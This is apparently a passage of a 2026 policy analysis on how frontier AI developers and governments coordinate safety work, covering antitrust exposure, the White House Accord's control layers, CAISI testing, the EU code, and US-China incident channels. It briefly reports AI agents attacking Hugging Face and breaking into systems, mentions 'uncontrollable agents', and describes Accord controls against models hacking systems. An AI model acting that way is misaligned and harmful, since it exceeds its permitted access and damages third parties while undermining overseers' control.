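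Guidance from officials would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. The subscribers say that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's essay, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

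The evidence described in these reports looks thin. Musk's "Dario is right" is praise for an essay, and courts require facts that point to an agreement rather than merely similar behaviour. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. But if there were a real pact, and it made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 10 million people for six months, the loss would be $120 million and triple damages would be $360 million.

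Only Congress could remove that risk for a voluntary pact. Senators at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Judging by its headline, the exemption seems not to have lasted. Felstead mentions the Defense Production Act as another possible route. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give those companies a defence against antitrust claims.

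Congress could attach membership conditions to an exemption. It could protect urgent warnings within any small group, since requiring balance or consensus there would only cause delay. For a common standard, it could require the five criteria and extend the protection to participating companies, which the 2004 statute does not do. For a slowdown, it could require an official to hear from developers outside the pact before approving each pause and setting its end date. Ferguson's suspicion would then be easier to answer, because the leading companies could no longer decide alone how long to stop competing.

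## How governments shape membership

Governments can influence who belongs by inviting particular firms to take part, or by making participation a condition of something the firms want, such as a contract. They can also recognise a body's standards in law, so that following them helps a firm meet a legal duty, or threaten to write rules themselves if the firms don't act. An antitrust exemption with conditions is another option, but a harder one, because it would need an act of Congress.

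A government's threat to legislate can fail to bring every firm into a voluntary scheme, even when all of them would gain from it. Suppose joining costs a firm 3, a law would cost it 10, and a scheme with six members lowers the chance of a law from 60% to 20%. The scheme then lowers each firm's expected cost from a law by 4, which is more than the cost of joining. But if five firms have already joined, and the sixth firm's absence would raise the chance of a law by only 10 percentage points, the sixth saves only 1 by joining and will stay out. The threat works better if the government says it will legislate unless every named firm joins.

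### The 2023 commitments and the FMF

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One commitment was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards on frontier safety. Five days later, four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). They had presumably been planning it already, so the White House may not have caused it, but the commitment gave rivals a respectable public reason to organise.

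The White House did not specify who should belong to the forum. It asked the companies to work closely with civil society and academia "as appropriate", which let the companies decide how much to involve them. Eight more firms made the commitments in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Only six of the 16 are known to have belonged to the FMF. The other ten did not necessarily break their commitment, since almost any forum would satisfy it.

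The commitments also depended on the president who had asked for them. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 firms after the 2024 election whether they would keep their commitments under Trump. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article also cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on the commitments that outsiders would have found most useful, which were public reporting and ways for third parties to report problems.

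Voluntary commitments can outlast the government that requested them. In its June 2026 proposal for federal rules, OpenAI lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks. Firms that helped shape such commitments can later ask legislators to start from them, which leaves uninvited firms to argue for changes.

### A consortium for hundreds, testing for a few

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department launched a consortium for its AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. The consortium had more than 200 members, recruited through an open call for applicants. They included the leading developers, along with universities, civil-society groups and companies such as Mastercard. Members signed a research agreement and joined working groups on subjects such as testing and labelling AI-generated content. They could contribute to the government's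 guidance, but the government decided what to publish.

The government could also change the consortium's purpose, and the members, though numerous, did not control its agenda. In March 2025 Wired reported that members had received a new version of the agreement, which dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias".

The institute's testing agreements were much more exclusive. It signed the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards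 or none, which they would not send to 200 organisations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Under the five agreements, each developer deals with the government separately, so the developers do not become members of any group. This avoids some of the problems of a closed body, because a developer does not have to show its unreleased model to a competitor and rivals have fewer chances to make an unlawful agreement. The government can also compare the results and warn several developers about the same fault. But developers do not learn what their rivals are doing unless the government tells them, so the agreements would not by themselves support a joint slowdown.

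Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies that have agreed to testing as every major American frontier lab, which leaves out Meta. It also reports that the testing deals came one day after news that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. That news may have encouraged the companies to sign, though they had probably been negotiating for more than a day.

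An arrangement that relies on the government works only if the government is impartial. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, lost his job after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still kept its testing agreement, which suggests that technical cooperation can continue despite a political dispute.

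By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer has a reason to share less with the centre if it thinks its test results might reach people with whom it is quarrelling.

### A rulebook that few firms had seen

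On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a slimmer order than the one he had dropped in May. PPC Land (2026) describes its main mechanism as a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should draw on "broad stakeholder input".

The administration then worked out the details with far fewer people. On 4 August officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies, which agreed to it. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended and that the administration did not plan to publish the text. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

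Outsiders therefore could not see the capability threshold or the list of "trusted partners" that would get early access to the most powerful models. Early access would let a partner repair weaknesses in its systems before attackers had the same model, and start building products sooner. A company that does not know how the government chooses its partners can hardly apply to become one.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and their developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a review of up to 30 days, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved. Federal contracts could add to the pressure to take part. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep those contracts flowing while lawmakers criticised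 the administration's ad hoc approach. If officials preferred to buy reviewed models, a firm that sells to the government would have little choice.

The case for keeping test questions secret does not extend to the rules on who may take part. People on both sides of the debate over regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

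### The White House Accord

The White House Accord shows how a well-connected firm can use an invitation to influence an agreement. At the state dinner for China's president in September, Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and they discussed AI regulation. He then talked to Huang about principles that the companies could put to Trump. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives' lunch at the White House and that Huang helped win support for it. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

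Six executives signed the accord with Trump on 29 September: Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several others who attended but did not sign, including Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. Microsoft is the most surprising non-signatory, because it helped found the FMF and had signed a testing agreement in May.

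The Accord asks each company for four layers of control. It originally set no timetable, but on 3 December the signatories agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force (CNA, 2026).

| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
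| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord more useful, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work with no standards to audit against, or help write the ones they will use. The standards are also "internal", which suggests each company will write its own. A company with undemanding standards could then pass its audit more easily than a stricter rival.

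The board committees have a similar weakness. An independent director can use the auditor's report to ask awkward questions. But at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who want to delay a product need his support to keep their seats.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that companies were already taking some of the steps the Accord's signatories promised, or had previously committed to them. Trump said he might name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The Accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but on the day he signed it, Trump promised never to stifle AI. A firm that ignored the Accord would therefore have had little reason to expect a law in response.

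### Where the Accord leaves SAFA

SAFA could certify the auditors that the Accord now requires the six companies to hire. It would also do things the Accord has no process for, such as setting rules for incident reports.

SAFA and the Accord are more likely to compete over safety standards. According to Mascellino, the Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is also SAFA's purpose. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be SAFA's only founding members, but they are just half of the Accord's six signatories. Meta, another signatory, could reasonably prefer to discuss a capability threshold within the Accord, where it has as much standing as OpenAI. The December milestones include no date for any joint standard, so SAFA still has time to produce one first.

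The Accord might also weaken SAFA without doing SAFA's job. Officials and large customers could decide that six signatures and six auditors are enough, and stop caring whether the auditors are any good. The auditors' first contracts should help settle this. If they refer to a common standard, it will matter a great deal which group wrote it. If each company has negotiated its own terms, the Accord will have added auditing but very little coordination.

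### Europe's code of practice

The European Union relies on legal recognition. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. Its first two chapters cover transparency and copyright duties, which apply to every provider. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most advanced models, who are normally expected to use independent outside evaluators.

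Independent experts led the drafting, which was unusually open and took about ten months. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil-society groups and copyright holders, could comment on three drafts. But developers also had their own workshops with the experts, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave developers privileged access.

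Once the code was finished, participation narrowed from a wide consultation to something closer to a closed group. Only companies that provide models can sign the code, and signatories discuss how to apply it in a taskforce chaired by the European Commission's AI Office. Academics who spent months improving the safety chapter have no seat on the taskforce.

Signing the code brings legal benefits. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, while other companies must prove compliance by other adequate means. The Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. It also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when setting fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover of $200 billion, the maximum is $6 billion. If signing reduced the risk of such a fine from 2% to 1%, it would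 lower the expected fine by $60 million.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts, particularly those on copyright. More than 20 companies signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

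Meta must still meet its duties under the Act, and xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The EU can therefore tolerate a refusal much better than SAFA could, because the Act applies whether or not a company signs the code, which only makes compliance easier. The EU can also let a company sign only one chapter without weakening the others.

The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was not ready or adequate by August 2025. This gave developers who disliked parts of the draft a reason to finish it, since they would have had less influence over the Commission's rules.

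### Verification without membership

State laws on independent verification in California and Illinois offer a way for an outsider to examine a developer's safety work without an industry body. Competitors don't have to admit the developer to a group or vote on the result.

Governments can require such verification or reward it. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have rewarded it. The attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would appeal most to rich developers, which have a lot to lose in court. A careless start-up with few assets might not seek certification. A compulsory audit would cover that start-up too, but only if the start-up met the law's threshold and there were enough competent auditors.

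Verification also leaves some of the old problems unsolved. Developers may still look for lenient auditors, so a state has to be willing to withdraw its approval of an auditor. Auditors also need technical standards, and the most detailed ones may come from the FMF or SAFA. The leading developers could then influence an audit of a competitor without a formal role in it. A state could reduce this influence by consulting the competitor before adopting the standard.

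### The Dumfries House Principles

A convener can bring rivals together without legal power. King Charles hosted technology leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and on 4 December he launched ten principles that grew out of the meeting. The Ditchley Foundation ran further confidential discussions before the launch, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped to develop the principles. Microsoft and Amazon, which had not signed the White House Accord, sent executives to the launch.

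The principles call for caution at the frontier, human control, and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. They are not meant as regulation and have no means of enforcement. One principle, quoted by The National, is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Hugging Face could not work out from this how much of its losses OpenAI ought to pay. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to put the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

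The principles may matter more as a first draft of a later agreement. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester that November. Confidential drafting does little harm when the text binds nobody. But if Burnham's agreement borrowed from the principles, people outside the discussions would have missed the stage when their objections were easiest to accommodate.

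### Do governments widen participation?

Governments have brought in firms that the developers' own body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), did not. The table shows eight large companies. A dash means that a company is not known to have taken part. The FMF column includes past members, and the EU column is as of August 2025.

| Company | 2023 commitments | FMF | US testing agreement | White House Accord | EU code |
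|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Refused |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | – | – | Yes | Yes | One chapter |

Nvidia and xAI never joined the FMF, but governments brought both into other arrangements. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column, and the same three are planning SAFA. They would bring to it more experience of working with governments than any rival has, and they have had more chances to influence what governments want.

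Smaller organisations did best where a government issued an open call, as happened with the American consortium and the European code. They did worst when officials needed quick agreement from a few powerful firms and met them privately. The August framework and the Accord both came out of these meetings, and Zuckerberg's seat at a dinner gave Meta an opportunity that no start-up had. But open calls mostly gave people the right to comment, while the private meetings produced the review arrangements and the promises that the largest developers are now carrying out.

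CAISI has to be somewhat selective because it has too few staff to test every start-up's model, and it makes sense to start with the most advanced developers. But it could publish the capability level at which a developer may ask for testing, and give reasons when it refuses. This would also protect large developers that fall out with the government. Anthropic had access to almost every meeting in 2026, but the Pentagon's decision in March showed how quickly officials can turn against a firm they usually invite.

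## Developers in China and other countries

The eight large companies compared above are all American. If they all agreed to slow down, developers in China could keep going and catch up. Admitting Chinese developers to the same body would improve its coverage but also give them information that the American members and the US government want to keep from them.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

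Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. This was the highest score at the time. The leading open-weight models were Chinese and scored lower. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and cited 45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

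These scores cover only released models. American companies have stronger unreleased models, such as those that found the weaknesses in cryptography, so the real gap may be larger. It may also be larger if developers have trained their models on questions like those in the tests. An overall score is also weak evidence about any one danger, since a model that trails by 12 points overall could be just as good at breaking into computers.

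Assessments of Chinese AI also depend on what is being compared. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* quotes a Stanford University report from late 2025, which found that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead". The report focused on open-weight models, where China is strongest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". He was defending American export controls, and a country with poor chips can still have good models.

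A lead of seven months would give American developers some room to slow down. If they slowed to half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close after 14 months. But if Chinese developers owe half their progress to copying American models, they would slow to three-quarters speed, and the gap would take 28 months to close. This estimate ignores any existing American models that Chinese developers have not finished copying.

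Chinese developers may also have little interest in pausing while they are behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That resembles the outcome in the KU Leuven model where the leader pauses and the laggard races.

### Why admission is difficult

Several Chinese developers are probably capable enough to join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its definition of a frontier model lets in developers nearly a year behind the leaders, and its published membership conditions don't mention nationality.

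The FMF's members exchange warnings about what their models can do. A Chinese competitor that received these warnings would also learn what to try to build. American members run the same risk with one another, but they can sue one another in the same courts.

A Chinese member might also have to pass on what it learned. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days. If an American developer warned the others about a flaw and a Chinese member found it in its own software, the Chinese government could learn of it before anyone had fixed it. Chinese companies could raise a similar objection, because OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptography findings before anyone else.

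American export controls add a legal risk. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so companies need a licence to send it technology covered by the export rules. Explaining such technology in a meeting can count as sending it. The rules mostly exempt published information, so it is much easier to share a public safety standard with Zhipu than a confidential warning.

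### Sharing information about copied models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies call it adversarial when an outsider does it against their terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

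By April, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the FMF to help one another detect such attempts, identify who was behind them and block them, according to Hindustan Times. Sharing information can help because one company may see nothing odd in a customer's questions until it learns that the customer is asking two rivals the same things. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the others and the FMF declined to comment. The companies have not published what they share, and unnamed sources said that uncertainty about antitrust law limited the exchange.

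Sharing may not stop the copying. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that direct attacks may be fairly simple to block, but that stopping developers from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated methods, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

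The companies have a security reason and a commercial one. A copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, such as refusing to help someone make a deadly pathogen. Most Chinese developers also release their models' parameters, so nobody could withdraw a dangerous copy. The commercial reason is that cheap copies take customers. One person familiar with US officials' findings told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

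A copy of an Anthropic model with no safeguards would be dangerous regardless of its price, while a copy that kept every safeguard and sold for half the price would hurt Anthropic without making anyone less safe. The FMF's members look for breaches of their terms of service, which would cover both copies, so their effort goes beyond what the security argument alone can justify.

Another safety argument is that less copying would leave more time for a slowdown. In the example above, if American developers slowed to half speed and prevented all copying, Chinese developers would make half their usual progress and the gap would stay at seven months. This result depends heavily on how much Chinese developers copy, and as of April the American companies had not published evidence of that.

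China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation after several US agencies issued an advisory about distillation in September. It called the practice common and technically neutral, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) report the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

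The ministry was answering the US government, but the accused companies have their own reason to distrust the FMF. To DeepSeek, the FMF is now partly a place where competitors compare evidence against it. DeepSeek would be unwise to report faults in its models there, and if the accusation is right, the FMF's members have good reason not to tell DeepSeek about faults in theirs. This distrust probably affects the FMF's public guidance less, because Chinese engineers can use a good test whoever wrote it, though a Chinese regulator might find the guidance awkward to endorse.

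The FMF could limit this damage by moving its work on distillation elsewhere. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a centre for sharing and analysing information, partly to deal with distillation. If such a centre took over this work, the FMF could again present itself as a safety organisation.

### Promises made in Seoul and in China

American and Chinese developers have already signed one set of safety commitments together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made these commitments to the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included China's Zhipu, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, as well as the main American developers. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese.

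That December, 17 Chinese companies made separate commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, which works closely with a research institute under the industry ministry. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu all signed.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training | Test models for safety before release |
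| Openness | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Tell the public more about models' abilities and limits |
| Thresholds | Each company decides which risks would be intolerable | None |
| Duty to stop | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep it below the thresholds | None |

Zhipu's signature in Seoul shows that a Chinese developer was willing to promise, at least on paper, to stop work on a model that was too dangerous. But neither text lets one company inspect another, and the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, so a company could set them high and continue its work without breaking its promise.

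By December 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, and none was Chinese. However, five of the eight signatories missing from METR's list weren't Chinese either, so nationality explains only part of the failure to publish. Zhipu also had its own reason to lose interest, since the US put it on the Entity List a month before the deadline.

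The Chinese commitments are harder to assess because they set no thresholds that an outsider could check. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese safety framework in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross, but commercial developers don't have to adopt them.

### Governments as the members

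In September 2026 a group of governments proposed a body whose members would be states rather than companies. The proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), names leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It stayed open for signature, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

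The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

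Under this plan, a developer's own government would represent it, so it would not need its rivals' permission to take part. The plan's weakness is its list of signatories, which at the launch did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, according to Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Without the two leading countries, the United States and China, an AI agency would have few frontier developers to inspect. The IAEA, by contrast, had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members from its first year.

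The US and China are now talking directly about AI, after an unpromising start. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for restrictions as "a trap". The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

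In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on which dangers matter most, and listed non-state hackers and uncontrollable agents (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). By November he also expected them to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

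After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main AI result Bessent announced was that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Xi called for more coordination against AI risks, although three days earlier the US had restricted remote access to advanced chips and China had objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Export controls had derailed the talks in 2024, so it is encouraging that the leaders kept talking about AI this time. But neither account of the meeting shows that the incident channel is working yet.

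### Which tasks need shared membership

An incident channel doesn't require American and Chinese developers to belong to the same body, because each government can collect reports from its own companies and pass on what the other needs to know. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

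The threshold for an alert may be hard to agree on. Triolo expects an alert when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company as they attacked Hugging Face, Triolo's threshold would have required an alert, but Chan's might not have.

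The recipient also has to believe the alert. A government that had ordered an attack could claim that an agent had acted on its own. Technical records would make a true alert more convincing, but they might reveal how the agent worked. The two sides need to decide in advance what evidence to send, since they would be unlikely to agree on it during a crisis.

Separate bodies can cooperate on other tasks as well:

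- Testing methods can cross the border in published papers, as long as the authors leave out questions that would help someone build a weapon.
- Two standards bodies could accept each other's certificates. A developer would then need only one audit, but each body would have to trust the other's auditors.
- Detailed advice on repairing a secret flaw is the best reason for shared membership, because engineers may need to talk to one another. It is also where trade secrets and export controls cause the most trouble.
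- A slowdown needs both sides to accept the same limits and let somebody check them. Developers could follow those limits while belonging to separate national bodies.

Verification would be the hardest part of a slowdown. American developers have struggled to agree on what METR and other American evaluators may see, and they would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors the same access as an employee. Inspectors from third countries might be more acceptable to both sides. This is a practical reason to create the institution that the September statement proposes, though it would work only if the US and China joined.

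### How other countries see American rules

Developers in countries such as Canada and France might have to follow an American standard to sell in the US, even if they had no part in writing it. Hassabis's proposed regulator would be American but would cover frontier developers of any nationality. According to Stan, OpenAI has similarly asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI systems.

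Other governments have mostly asked for a share in the work. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The November call from Paris says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways (Libnanews' *International security of the AI*, 2026). None of them was commenting on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), but a standard written by three American companies would be hard to reconcile with their positions.

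There is less evidence about developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Mistral signed both the EU's code and the Paris call, so it is willing to accept common rules when governments bring the companies together. Neither fact shows how Cohere or Mistral would respond to an invitation from SAFA.

Foreign developers also have an interest in not having to follow several sets of rules. If Europe, Australia and SAFA each required a separate $5 million audit, a developer selling in all three markets would pay $15 million to have the same model examined three times. SAFA could reduce that cost by accepting foreign audits of equal quality.
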